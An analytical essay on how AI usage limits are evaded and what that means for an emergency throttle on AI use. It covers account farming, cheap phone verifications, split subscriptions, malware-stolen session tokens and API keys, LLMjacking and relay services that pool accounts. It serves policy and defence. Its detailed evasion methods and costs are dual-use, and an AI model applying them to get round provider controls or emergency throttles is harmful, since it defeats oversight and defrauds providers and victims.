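# Evading AI usage limits with multiple accounts and resellers, and what it means for an emergency throttle

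## Usage limits, accounts and emergency throttles

Companies that sell access to large AI models set usage limits, which cap how much one account may use per minute, day, week or month. They also limit spending and refuse customers from some countries. People get round these restrictions by holding many accounts, sharing or stealing credentials, buying from unauthorised resellers, or moving to another provider when one cuts them off. In ordinary times this costs the providers money and weakens regional bans. It would matter more if providers had to reduce AI use quickly, for instance because a model was behaving dangerously or attackers were using it on a large scale. An emergency throttle of this kind is a temporary, deliberate cut in the AI use that providers serve, short of switching models off. Its leakage is the share of the intended cut that does not happen because users get round it.

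### How a request reaches a model

OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini run in data centres, and users reach them over the internet. When someone sends a message in a chat window, the provider's servers look up the account it came from, check that the account has allowance left, run the model and return the answer. Software does the same through an application programming interface (API), which, as Qian explains in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, lets developers connect their own programs directly to a model. Each such request carries an API key, a secret string that identifies the account to charge but not who is making the request. The provider measures the work in tokens, units of about four characters of English text.

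Customers either pay a flat monthly subscription that comes with a usage allowance or pay for each token through the API. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Codex Pricing* listed both options for the company's coding tool: a Plus plan at $20 a month, Pro plans at $100 and $200, and an API key billed by the token. The $200 plan carried twenty times the Plus allowance for ten times the price. *About Claude's Max plan usage* lists similar flat plans at $100 and $200, with five and twenty times the usage per session of Anthropic's cheaper Pro plan. A flat plan is profitable for the provider as long as enough subscribers leave part of their allowance unused. Someone who uses all of it may get tokens for far less than the API price, and this gap is one of the things resellers exploit.

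### The limits now in force

The most basic limits are on speed. Anthropic's *Rate limits*, a reference page for developers, lists separate limits for requests, input tokens and output tokens. An organisation on the Start tier may send Claude Opus 5.5 up to 4,000 requests and 2 million input tokens a minute, and receive up to 400,000 output tokens. The allowance refills continuously, so a limit of 60 requests a minute may be enforced as one a second. Text cached from an earlier request does not count towards the input limit. A customer who draws four fifths of its input from the cache can therefore send 10 million tokens a minute under a 2-million limit, and if that limit were lowered, a customer could make up part of the lost capacity by drawing more of its input from the cache. OpenAI also restricts how fast traffic may grow. Its *Rate limits* page advises customers sending more than one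 million input tokens a minute to increase traffic by no more than 50 per cent every fifteen minutes.

Providers also cap spending, and the caps rise with a customer's payment record. OpenAI lets an organisation that has bought $5 of credit use up to $500 a month, and raises the cap to $200,000 a month once the organisation has bought $500. Google also caps spending within any ten minutes, at $10 for its lowest paid tier. It opens its highest tier only to customers who have paid $1,000 and made their first payment at least 30 days earlier. Anthropic may start new organisations on an Evaluation tier with limits below its standard ones, partly to prevent fraud.

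| Provider | Rate limits attach to | Spending cap, entry paid tier | Spending cap, top published tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Organisation | $500 a month | $200,000 a month |
| OpenAI | Organisation and project | $500 a month | $200,000 a month |
| Google (mid-2026) | Project | $250 | $20,000 to over $100,000 |

Paid Claude plans have a session limit that resets every five hours and a weekly limit, according to Anthropic's *Understanding usage and length limits*. Use of the website, the desktop program and the coding tool all counts towards the same total. Subscribers who reach a limit can buy usage credits to continue, so in normal times the weekly limit mainly changes the price of further use rather than stopping it. An emergency throttle would also have to block use through these credits. Providers can change such limits quickly. 9to5Mac reported in August 2026 that OpenAI, after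 some weeks without a five-hour limit on its coding and work tools, would restore it for Plus accounts the next day, partly to smooth the load on its computers.

Regional bans restrict who can buy access at all. OpenAI's free API tier is open only to users from countries on its list. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, but Chinese groups could previously buy it through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. On 5 September 2025 the company barred any entity more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in unsupported regions. The rule covers a Singapore company, for example, even if its majority owner in Beijing holds it through a Dutch company. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ listed Russia, North Korea and Iran alongside China among the places already excluded. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) described the change as the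 first of its kind by an American AI company.

The rule works only as well as the seller can identify who controls an account. OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude* relays a claim by unnamed people familiar with the matter that Ant Financial gave its employees corporate Claude accounts, which they accessed through an intranet connected to the firm's Singapore entity.

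### Why people evade them

People use multiple accounts or resellers to get more usage than one account allows, to get a lower price, or because they live or work where the provider does not sell. The same customer often has more than one of these motives. Qian describes Chinese developers who cannot buy Claude directly and who use relay services, unauthorised resellers that forward requests through their own accounts. Many of these services charge one yuan for a dollar's worth of tokens, 70 to 90 per cent below the official price. Demand persists even though there are good Chinese models. WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions* describes engineers and academics in China who preferred Claude for writing code.

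The clearest example of demand for volume is distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller and cheaper ones. A competitor can do the same with a model it does not own, but it needs bulk access to collect enough answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of drawing more than 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In DeepSeek's case, Anthropic reported synchronised traffic across accounts with shared payment methods, which it interpreted as an effort to raise throughput and avoid detection.

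Qian thinks this picture of a handful of laboratories is too narrow, because it leaves out a much larger public market of students, professors, hobbyists and working programmers, most of whom want a coding assistant. This matters for a throttle because a provider could hope to find and cut off a few laboratories if they accounted for most evasion, but a broad retail market would remain after any number of closures.

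### What an emergency throttle would restrict

Measures short of shutdown were proposed before the present models existed. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a proposal for how AI developers should respond to incidents, lists caps on prompts, calls and users, blocklists, allowlists and, as the most severe measure, full removal from the market. In July 2026 two members of the U.S. House of Representatives, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). Lieu's office, in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), said it would require developers to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. The bill's text is weaker on throttling. It would require developers to keep the ability to stop a model, end access to it, suspend particular users and shut it down, but it puts throttling in a separate list of graduated measures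 that the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consider requiring. The bill would cover only companies with at least $500 million a year in revenue from AI, so smaller providers would be free to take on displaced users.

An episode a month earlier had shown what can happen without such gradations. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic switched off its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after the Commerce Department used export controls to bar it from giving foreigners access (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026). The order concerned people of certain nationalities, but all customers lost the models. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, told AI companies to consider whether they needed controls to establish their users' nationality. The department lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic said it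 would begin restoring access the next day, according to a company notice reproduced by Willison (2026). Lieu, arguing for the bill, complained that the country had nothing between "do nothing" and a worldwide shutdown. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found that the industry's safety frameworks also lack clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response.

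A throttle could take four forms, which a provider might combine.

Providers can throttle use by lowering the limits they already enforce on each account, for example to a set number of prompts per user per hour. This needs little new infrastructure and spreads the cut over all customers, but it assumes that each customer has only one account.

A provider can cap its total output by running the model more slowly or on fewer chips, without needing to identify its users. Extra accounts cannot raise that total, but if the provider divides the remaining capacity by account, they give their owner a larger share and leave less for customers with only one account. Users can also switch to a provider that has no cap.

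Giving priority to essential users would keep hospitals and power companies, for example, connected while others wait. *Deployment Corrections* proposes an allowlist for this, naming customers who keep access when the developer cuts off everyone else. Being on the list makes an account more valuable to outsiders. In one of the paper's hypothetical scenarios, a developer under attack considers leaving approved customers connected but decides against it because the attackers might break into those customers' accounts.

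Suspending a particular user is the narrowest form of emergency throttle and disturbs the fewest people. The House bill covers suspending an "account, user, or use pattern", but an account may not correspond to a single user or use pattern. *Deployment Corrections* observes that paying customers are easier to identify than the people who use an application built on top of a model. The provider may see those people only as traffic from the application's account. A suspended person who can open another account may lose access for only a few hours.

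### An account is not a person

Except for the cap on total output, these measures limit people through their accounts. OpenAI states that its limits apply at the organisation and project level, "not user level". Google counts usage by project rather than by API key, so ten keys in one project share one allowance, while ten separate accounts have ten allowances. Someone who controls *N* accounts, each with a ceiling *L*, can use up to *N* × *L*. If *L* is halved, they can keep the same total by doubling *N*.

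Anthropic's figures on distillation suggest that each account may need to send few requests. Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts average roughly 670 per account, fewer than the number of requests an organisation on the Start tier may now send Opus 5.5 in one minute. Usage varied widely between accounts, since Moonshot's alleged 3.4 million exchanges went through only hundreds of them. Even so, a per-account limit would have had to be very tight to slow the whole operation much. Conversely, Qian describes resellers who divide a single $200 subscription among several customers. Suspending that account cuts off all of them without revealing who any of them is.

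Computer scientists call the use of many false identities a Sybil attack. The name comes from Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002), a Microsoft Research paper on peer-to-peer systems, in which computers store files or do work for one another with nobody in charge. Giving the same task to several participants protects these systems, but the protection fails if those participants are really one participant using several identities.

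Douceur's model favors the defenders by assuming that every message arrives, nobody can flood the network, and cryptography prevents anyone from stealing another's identity. But participants know each other only through messages, and no trusted agency vouches for anyone. A participant can then accept a newcomer only by testing it directly or by relying on the word of identities it has already accepted.

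A direct test has to be a task that one machine could not do for two identities at once, such as solving two computational puzzles within a time limit. It must also be easy enough for the weakest honest participant to pass. So an attacker with ρ times the weakest participant's resources can pass as ρ participants (rounded down). For example, a machine fifty times as powerful can pass as fifty participants. This limit holds only if all identities take the test at the same time. Otherwise, the attacker can pass the test, free its resources and return under a new name as often as it likes.

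Requiring accepted identities to vouch for newcomers does not stop attackers from creating fake ones. If a newcomer needs *q* identities to vouch for it, a group of at least *q* attackers, or a smaller group with enough computing power to pass as *q* participants, can vouch for an unlimited number of fake identities. If the honest participants run their tests at different times, even the weakest single attacker can create several identities. The attacker divides the honest participants into groups of *q* and shows each group a different identity in turn, and each group vouches for the one it saw. With 1,000 honest participants and *q* set at 50, the attacker gets 20 identities.

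A system without a trusted authority could avoid these results only if all participants had nearly equal resources, they all tested every identity at the same time, and the number of vouchers required exceeded the number of bad participants in the whole system. Douceur proves the lemmas, but his claim that no large system can meet these conditions is a judgement, though it is hard to dispute where the participants range from students to companies.

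An AI provider is better placed than a peer-to-peer network to stop one person from holding many accounts, because it is the central authority over its accounts and can ask for any proof it likes. Douceur's result therefore does not show that account limits must fail, but it does show that a provider gains little from tests of resources alone. OpenAI's $5 minimum purchase is such a test. A customer with $5,000 can pass it a thousand times and still spend all the money on usable credit. Google's 30-day wait is no stronger over the long run, because any number of accounts can wait out the 30 days at the same time. It would help more in a sudden emergency, because it would keep accounts opened after the announcement out of the top tier.

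Phone numbers and payment cards fall somewhere between a resource test and a certificate. Douceur warned that some systems implicitly rely on an outside authority, and that changes at that authority can undo their security. For example, some systems tell computers apart by internet addresses that another body assigns. A provider that asks for a phone number similarly relies on telephone companies to limit how many numbers people can get.

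According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, certification is the only approach that could eliminate the attack completely, but Douceur gives no method for ensuring that each participant receives only one identity. In practice, someone has to check by hand or in person, which may be slow and expensive in a large system. The certifier must also find and revoke lost or stolen identities. A provider that asks its account holders for identity documents has to do both.

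## How accounts and credentials are obtained in bulk

A relay service has to keep replacing the accounts that providers close. It can buy newly opened accounts, split subscriptions held by real customers, or use stolen access. Qian describes its suppliers: merchants who register or buy accounts in bulk, platforms that rent out foreign phone numbers, dealers in payment cards, and programmers who reverse-engineer the provider's software to learn what it checks. An account may cost its supplier a few cents, $200 a month, or nothing, depending on which of the provider's checks the supplier has evaded.

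### New accounts and free credit

Account farming means opening or acquiring many accounts to use or sell their combined allowance. The simplest kind collects the free credit that providers give new users. According to Qian, Anthropic gives each new API account $5, so a farmer with a thousand accounts has $5,000 of credit. The farmer needs a phone number that can receive a text message to open each account.

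Sellers of verification messages operate openly. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) describes an index of what these sellers charge to verify a new account on more than 500 platforms. The researchers identified 17 sellers, picked the ten with the most web traffic, and use four of them at a time to calculate prices. Over the year to July 2025, a verification cost an average of $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $0.08 in Russia. It cost $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan, because SIM cards are more expensive there and buyers have to show photo identification. The university gives no price for any AI provider. Its averages cover social networks, shops, games and dating apps, so they are only a rough guide to the cost of verifying a Claude or ChatGPT account.

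Cheap verifications often fail. When the Cambridge team tried to verify American Facebook accounts, 21 per cent of attempts worked with one large seller and more than 90 per cent with another. Much of the difference came from the type of phone number. Companies that handle business messaging issue virtual numbers by the thousand, and many platforms recognise and refuse them. A number on a physical SIM card looks like an ordinary customer's, but the seller needs a bank of phones to run the cards. If a buyer paid the average price of an American verification for every attempt, including failures, a working account would cost about 29 cents from the better seller and $1.24 from the worse one.

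That difference determines whether farming is profitable, because a reseller gets much less than $5 for $5 of credit. *Free tokens for sale* (August 2026), an investigation by Okta, which sells login and identity software, describes a reseller that charged customers 5 to 15 per cent of the official price per token. At that rate, a farmed Anthropic account brings in between 25 and 75 cents. A 29-cent verification leaves a thin margin before the farmer pays for internet addresses and labour. A $1.24 verification means a loss, and Japanese prices would mean a larger one. A provider could therefore probably make farming the credit unprofitable by accepting only physical SIM cards or by cutting the credit to $1. It would still face farmers who want the account itself, since a verified account can also hold a paid subscription.

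*Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts*, a ten-month study from more than a decade ago, tracked the sale of Google accounts that had passed a phone check. According to its slides, these accounts cost 10 to 100 times as much as unverified ones. The researchers paid $85 to $500 for them, apparently per thousand, while a thousand Yahoo accounts cost $8. Sellers then found free internet phone numbers, and the market price of verified Google accounts fell by 30 to 40 per cent until Google began to penalise some verifications that used them. A phone check therefore raises the cost of an account, but only while the provider keeps acting against new sources of cheap numbers.

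Many providers also ask for a payment card. A card shows that the customer can pay, and it lets the provider link accounts that share one, as Anthropic did with the accounts it attributed to DeepSeek. Qian mentions dealers who supply overseas cards to operators inside China. Virtual cards, which are card numbers issued for a single purchase or a single day, make accounts even harder to link because each account can have its own. Providers cannot easily ban virtual cards because legitimate customers use them too. Emily Sands of the payments company Stripe, interviewed in Every's *How Stripe Is Building for an Agent-native World*, said that they make up about 15 per cent of legitimate card transactions with AI companies on Stripe. Some buyers avoid cards entirely. Fishbein (2026), in *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference*, describes middlemen who accept cryptocurrency without an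 identity check and then fund an ordinary provider account for the customer, so the payment trail stops at the middleman.

Credits for new cloud customers and for start-ups are worth far more than $5. The reseller that Okta investigated told its customers that it pooled Amazon cloud accounts, each with $100 of introductory credit that could pay for Claude. Amazon offered another $100 to new customers who completed certain tasks. The first $100 brings in $5 to $15 when resold at 5 to 15 per cent of the official price, which easily covers a phone verification and a virtual card. The operators had left a status page public, and Okta saw there that the service had 881 users, 872 of them active.

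A second reseller told customers that it ran on start-up credit. Anthropic gives start-ups $25,000 to $100,000 in credit, and Google offers AI start-ups up to $350,000. At the same resale prices, one successful application for $100,000 could earn a reseller $5,000 to $15,000. Getting a company through review is presumably harder than receiving a text message, but the applicant needs to do it only once. Okta has weaker evidence for this reseller's claim. A sample answer in the reseller's documentation carried an identifier typical of Google's cloud, but none of the answers in Okta's own test did. Both resellers also had a reason to tell customers that their tokens came from promotional credit, because it sounds more acceptable than stolen cards.

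Qian also lists corporate and educational discounts among the sources but gives no prices. Neither Qian nor Okta reports abuse of providers' special-access programmes for security researchers.

### How common fake sign-ups are

Most of the figures on volume come from Stripe, which handles payments for many AI companies and sells them a fraud filter. Sands told Fortune (2026) in May that abuse of free trials had more than doubled in six months and had accelerated sharply in the last month. Sands put the six-month increase at fourfold in the Every interview. Lin and Wang report in *How Stripe Radar helps prevent free trial abuse* that Stripe's models detected 6.2 times as many abusive trials in February 2026 as in November 2025. It is clear enough that abuse is growing, but the rate is uncertain because the periods only partly overlap and an improving filter will detect more abuse even if the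 amount stays the same.

Stripe attributes one in six attempted sign-ups at AI services to a bad actor, and blocked more than 3.3 million risky sign-ups in a month for eight fast-growing AI businesses, according to Subscription Insider's *Stripe’s AI Commerce Launches Put New Pressure on Subscription Checkout*. Endigest's *Analyzing first-party fraud trends*, an automated summary of a Stripe article, links a lower share of sign-ups, 7.4 per cent, to suspected multi-account abuse. Both figures can be right, because a bad actor with a stolen card may want only one account. Neither measures how much the fake accounts that got through used the models.

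Okta counted over 105,000 automated sign-up attempts from 251 internet addresses, or about 420 from each, at one AI video company that offered free trials. The most common email domain was a popular Chinese one, and many other attempts used disposable email addresses. Okta has given two different periods for these attempts. Its August report dates them from June 2023 to July 2026, or fewer than a hundred a day. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026), Okta's own summary of the research, places them all in one month of this year, or about 3,500 a day. A misprinted year in the August report would explain the difference, but until Okta corrects one of the two, the count is a poor guide to how intense the activity was.

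Buyers of farmed accounts also take risks. One seller offered Okta's researchers a "created" account at the video company for $40, saying the provider was more likely to shut down a hacked one. The offer was a fraud, and a criminal forum had already banned the seller for cheating customers. The sales argument still makes sense because a hacked account, unlike a farmed one, has an owner who may notice the bill and complain.

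### Sharing a subscription

A reseller can also buy an ordinary subscription, such as a $200 Claude plan, and split it among customers. According to Qian, each customer gets an hourly token quota, so that no one customer can use up the session limit for the rest. Other suppliers resell the unused part of a legitimate holder's allowance. SOCRadar, a threat-intelligence company, lists several free, publicly available programs that let many users share accounts or resell access to them.

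Account sharing violates the provider's assumption that each account serves one person. The phone number, card and name on the account can all be real, and the holder could pass a document and selfie check. The provider sees a customer who pays on time and uses the plan unusually heavily.

A rough calculation shows how resellers can profit from the gap between subscription and API prices. ChainCatcher, a cryptocurrency news site, put the official price of using Claude's coding tool at about $5 per million tokens in mid-2026. This figure is rough because Anthropic charges different rates for new input, cached input and output. At that price, $200 buys 40 million tokens through the API. Suppose a reseller instead spends $200 on a monthly subscription and sells its tokens at the common Chinese rate of one yuan (about 14 cents) per dollar of official value. To earn back the $200, or about 1,400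 yuan, the reseller must sell 280 million tokens, which have an official value of $1,400. Ten customers could each pay $20 for 28 million tokens that would cost $140 through the API. If the plan yields more than 280 million tokens a month, the reseller can sell the rest at a profit.

| Resale price per $1 of official value | Official value needed to recover $200 | Tokens, at $5 per million |
|---|---|---|
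| 30 cents | $667 | 133 million |
| 14 cents (one yuan) | $1,400 | 280 million |
| 10 cents | $2,000 | 400 million |

It is hard for outsiders to check whether a $200 plan yields this much, because Anthropic and OpenAI state its allowance as a multiple of a cheaper plan's. ChainCatcher reports that an hour of intensive coding can consume dozens of dollars at official prices. At $30 an hour, a programmer would use $1,400 in 47 hours, a little more than a working week, if the plan's weekly limits allowed it. The trade's persistence is only weak evidence that plans yield enough, because Qian reports that resellers may also answer with cheaper models or sell their customers' logs. Either would let them charge less than the subscription alone could support.

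Sharing also uses up allowance that the provider expected to go unused when it set its flat price. Ten people who work at different hours can keep one plan in use for most of the day, so the provider has to serve nearly the whole allowance for the same $200.

An emergency throttle would raise resellers' costs without ending the trade. If a provider halved every plan's allowance and kept the price the same, a reseller who had just broken even at 14 cents would need to charge 28 cents, still less than a third of the official API price. The reseller could restore the old volume by buying a second subscription, unless the provider had also stopped selling them.

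### Stolen logins and keys

When a reseller uses stolen access, the victim pays for the usage. A thief who takes over an established company's account also inherits its payment record, spending cap and rate limits, and so skips the waiting periods and low starting tiers for new accounts.

Much of the supply comes from malware that copies saved logins from infected computers. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* (September 2026) examined a batch of this data from 5,871 computers in 162 countries. A criminal vendor had released it on the messaging service Telegram on 2 August as a free sample for potential subscribers. Okta searched the data for API keys and session tokens. Session tokens are strings that keep a browser logged in, and are unrelated to the tokens providers use to measure text. Someone who loads a valid session token into another browser may enter the account without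 a password or a second login code.

The batch contained 561 Anthropic session tokens from 404 computers, about 7 per cent of those infected, and 164 of the tokens had not expired. Okta also found 2,937 encrypted login tokens, most of them issued by OpenAI. Google had the largest group, with 9,829 tokens from 4,144 computers, but a Google login opens mail and documents as well as Gemini. Okta concludes that most of the infected machines held AI-related session tokens, which is true only if every Google login counts as AI-related. Okta counted expiry dates rather than successful logins, and an unexpired token may be useless because the provider or the victim's employer may have ended the session or may accept logins only from known addresses.

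API keys were scarcer. Okta found 24 that still worked, for Google Gemini, OpenAI and two other services, or one for every 245 computers. Fishbein looked at older leaks, extracting 647 AI keys from files that people had uploaded to VirusTotal, a public malware-scanning service. Only three still worked, all of them Gemini keys that developers had left inside Android apps. Fishbein suspects that providers search the same collection for their own keys and cancel them. Together the two studies suggest that leaked keys lose their value quickly, so a reseller who depends on them needs a steady supply. Vendors of stolen data offer weekly and monthly subscriptions that would meet that need.

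Attackers also take over companies' cloud accounts, through which Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to AI models. The security company Sysdig named the practice LLMjacking, after large language models. *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) describes attackers who broke into a system through unpatched software, copied its cloud credentials, and ran a script that tested credentials against ten AI services. The script checked what each credential could do without itself running any real queries, and it also checked whether the owner was logging prompts. Sysdig found evidence of software for sharing a pool of stolen credentials and concluded that the attackers meant to sell access.

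The best-known figure in this field is Brucato's estimate that such an attack could cost a victim over $46,000 a day, which is a calculation, not an actual loss. It assumes that the attacker uses the full quota of 500,000 tokens a minute for Claude 2, a 2023 model, at an average of $0.016 per thousand tokens, or $11,520 a day. Multiplying that by four cloud regions with separate quotas gives $46,080. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) raised the estimate to over $100,000 a day because Claude 3 Opus cost more. A month later, Sysdig reported that a victim had been billed $30,000 for three hours. That is a rate of $240,000 a day, so the worst-case estimate was too low for at least one victim.

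| Cost to the victim | Source and date | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| $46,080 a day | Brucato, May 2024 | Calculation: full quota, four regions, Claude 2 prices |
| Over $100,000 a day | Sysdig, September 2024 | The same worst case with Claude 3 Opus |
| $30,000 in three hours | Sysdig, October 2024 | One victim |
| $25,000 | Okta, September 2026 | One software architect's bill |
| $600,000 in credits | Okta, September 2026 | One AI testing organisation, through a stolen key |
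| Nearly $1 million | Okta, September 2026 | One organisation, before it contained the fraud |

Okta does not say over what period its three victims' bills accumulated, so the bills cannot be converted into daily rates. The three cases became known because they were large.

The attacks come in bursts. Over several months of 2024, Sysdig recorded more than 85,000 requests from attackers to Amazon's model service, 61,000 of them within three hours on 11 July. CrowdStrike (2026), another security company, reports nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes in one campaign. SiliconANGLE adds that the attacker had given a hijacked identity administrator rights, filled in the form that unlocks the models, and kept sending requests until throttling set in. Rate limits slowed this attacker only after requests had reached the service at about 100,000 a minute.

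Many people use stolen access for ordinary purposes. Sysdig could read the prompts of attackers who had not checked for logging. About 95 per cent of these prompts concerned role-playing, mostly sexual. One user at a Russian university was working on a chatbot to show students their timetables and marks. Amazon had restricted its services in Russia, and Sysdig believes the user reached Claude through a bot hosted abroad. The sample excludes more careful attackers, so it probably understates serious criminal use.

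### Stolen cards, chargebacks and other people's chatbots

An operator can also open an account in the normal way and avoid paying for it. Qian reports that accounts bought with stolen or fraudulent credit cards enter the supply at almost no cost to the operator. Other operators pay with a valid card and later ask the bank to reverse the charge. The link blogger skybrian, in *An inside look at the relay market powering token resellers and fraud*, quotes an investigation by Matt Lenhard which found that abusers start these chargebacks after the usage period ends. A card check at purchase cannot prevent this because the card is valid. Prepayment does not protect the provider either, since the bank can reverse the payment after the operator's customers have used the tokens.

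Willison (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, highlights Lenhard's finding that resellers also send traffic through companies' unprotected customer-support bots. Each bot connects to a model with the company's own API key. If the bot accepts any request from anyone, a reseller can use it to write code or translate documents, and the company pays. The provider sees traffic from a customer in good standing. Willison, a programmer who builds such applications, wants providers to offer spending caps that cut off a key once it reaches a set amount.

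The security company Pillar used decoy servers to watch people search for such openings. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) reports 35,000 attack sessions on these servers between December 2025 and January 2026, about 970 a day. Automated scanners first looked for AI systems open to the internet. Two to eight hours later, on average, other machines tested what the scanners had found. A marketplace sold access to more than 30 AI services at 40 to 60 per cent below the official price. The targets included customer-support and sales bots that required no login.

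The 35,000 sessions include more than stolen model use. By late January, 60 per cent of the traffic came from a separate campaign looking for ways into companies' internal systems. Many of the other targets were servers on which companies run freely downloadable models themselves. Someone who steals time on one of these uses no capacity at OpenAI or Anthropic and would be unaffected if those companies throttled their services. Fishbein's survey of about 4,500 internet hosts found a more direct route to the large providers. Roughly a quarter of the hosts running one popular program used working keys to pass anyone's requests on to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

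### Why the supply survives closures

Most participants in the trade, as Qian describes it, handle one or two steps, and almost nobody runs the whole operation. A merchant can register accounts without knowing who will use them, and a relay operator can buy them without knowing how the merchant passed the phone check. When a provider closes an operator's accounts, merchants still have accounts to sell and customers still want tokens, so a replacement can appear within hours. Making a check harder can also create work for new specialists, such as the agents Qian describes who recruit people in poorer countries to pass identity checks.

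Specialists divide the work of stealing and selling access, with one group spreading the malware and another selling the data. Okta found tools that pick out AI accounts from millions of stolen records, and Kirk describes programs that test which logins still work. Morin (2026) argues in *LLMjacking* that buyers now need no technical skill because they can buy unauthorised access. Morin's main evidence for a commercial market is the operation that Cohen and Fogel had described a month earlier, so the two accounts do not independently confirm each other. Work in that operation was also less divided than Qian's account suggests, since Cohen and Fogel linked the machines that tested the targets to the marketplace that sold them.

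Qian's account rests on desk research and informal conversations, and Qian did not track supply after a particular closure. Okta's experience with one reseller is a small example that is consistent with the account. Okta reported the service to Cloudflare, which shields websites and hides where their servers are. Cloudflare put a phishing warning in front of the main site, but by 16 July it had declined to act on a second address for the same service.

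Sellers of phone verifications would stay in business even if every AI company stopped accepting their numbers, because one SIM card can verify accounts on hundreds of platforms. According to the Cambridge researchers, sellers recover the card's cost on popular services such as Facebook and Telegram and then profit from the rest. But they depend on phone networks, which governments can regulate. Britain passed a law against SIM farms in April 2025. Russia banned the registration of accounts through third parties, and by September 2025 sellers had suspended verifications with Russian numbers, though some kept selling numbers from other countries. A ban in one country therefore moves the trade to other countries unless the AI company also refuses numbers from those countries.

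Prices in these markets rise when demand jumps. In the 30 days before national elections, the cost of verifying a fake account rose by an average of 12 per cent for Telegram and 15 per cent for WhatsApp. A sudden limit on AI use would also bring a rush of buyers. If prices rose by a similar amount, an American verification would go from 26 cents to about 30, too small an increase to deter buyers. Prices could rise further, because the rush could be much larger than an election's and sellers hold limited stocks of working numbers, but the university reports millions of verifications for sale in the United States and Britain alone.

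### The unknown share of stolen access

Qian could not establish how large the supply from stolen cards is compared with farmed credit, shared subscriptions and discounts, though the two trades probably share some people and equipment. Stripe counts sign-ups, Okta counts logins on infected computers, and Sysdig counts requests made with credentials it was watching. None of these counts can be converted into a share of the tokens resellers deliver, so they don't settle the question. The two resellers whose user numbers Okta could see each had fewer than a thousand, and Okta considers the services it found a small fraction of the market.

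A provider planning a throttle would want to know how much of resellers' supply comes from each source, because its options differ by source. It could stop farmed credit within minutes by suspending free trials. Lower limits would reduce the usage available from each shared subscription, though resellers could buy more subscriptions. Stolen corporate accounts would be the hardest to deal with quickly, because they have the highest limits and some belong to organisations that the provider would want to keep connected. If resellers get a tenth of their supply from such accounts, the provider might accept the loss and look for the thieves afterwards. If they get half, a priority list that exempts large customers would leave much of the resale trade running.

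## How relay services pool accounts and resell access

A relay service makes a changing stock of accounts look like one ordinary API. Its customers get a key, a price list and an address for their software to send requests to. They never deal with the underlying accounts, which the operator buys, tops up and replaces.

### The path of a request

Suppose a programmer in Shanghai uses a coding tool with Claude and pays a relay for access. Qian explains that customers pay in yuan through WeChat or Alipay and need neither an overseas card nor a virtual private network. The tool sends its requests to the relay's server, outside China, instead of to Anthropic. Each request contains the programmer's instruction, the relevant parts of the code and a key that the relay issued. Anthropic would refuse this key because it has no record of it.

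The relay looks up the key, checks that the customer has money left, and picks an account from its pool. It replaces the key with that account's credentials and forwards the request. Anthropic treats it like any other request from that account and sends the answer to the relay. The relay counts the tokens, deducts their price from the customer's balance, and passes the answer on. A bug fix can take dozens of these round trips, because the tool sends a new request each time it has read a file or run a test.

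| Party | Sees | Does not see |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | The answer, the advertised model name, the relay's token count | Which account carried the request, which model answered |
| Relay | The full prompt and answer, the customer's key and payments | What happens further up, if it buys from another relay |
| Provider | The full prompt and answer, the pool account, the relay's address | Who the customer is and where they are |

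The relay can read the customer's text and keep a copy, because encryption protects it only in transit between the customer and the relay and between the relay and the provider. The provider also receives the text, sometimes with enough other information to identify the customer. Anthropic says it used request metadata to trace requests to individual researchers at DeepSeek and to match others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. An ordinary request, such as a student's question about a sorting function, would reveal much less.

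Several relays may stand between the customer and the model. Qian describes secondary resellers who buy access wholesale and repackage it for individual customers on the shopping site Taobao. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined one service that drew on more than 54 upstream suppliers, some openly labelled as being of undisclosed origin. Every relay in such a chain can read the prompt, and the reseller the customer pays may not know which model produced the answer.

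### Running the pool

Operators can use existing software. Willison notes that most relays run on two open-source programs with legitimate uses, such as spreading a company's requests across several API keys. Zhang and colleagues found this kind of software behind 11 of the 17 services they identified. The software issues keys to customers, routes their requests and retries any that fail.

Load balancing spreads requests over the pool so that no account reaches its limit while others sit unused. It also keeps each account's traffic closer to that of an ordinary customer. The relay also sets its own limits, such as the hourly quotas described earlier, which may differ from the provider's. Since customers are rarely all active at once, an operator can sell more allowance than the pool holds, much as providers do with flat-rate subscriptions.

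When a provider closes an account, the software can send the failed request through another, and the customer notices a short delay at most. The operator then adds a new account. Qian reports that operators also retire accounts before the provider flags them. In a pool of 100 equal accounts, each closure removes 1 per cent of capacity. Anthropic describes one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, so closing a thousand of them would have removed about 5 per cent. The company calls these networks "hydra clusters". They spread requests across Anthropic's API and the cloud platforms that sell Claude, and the largest one mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers.

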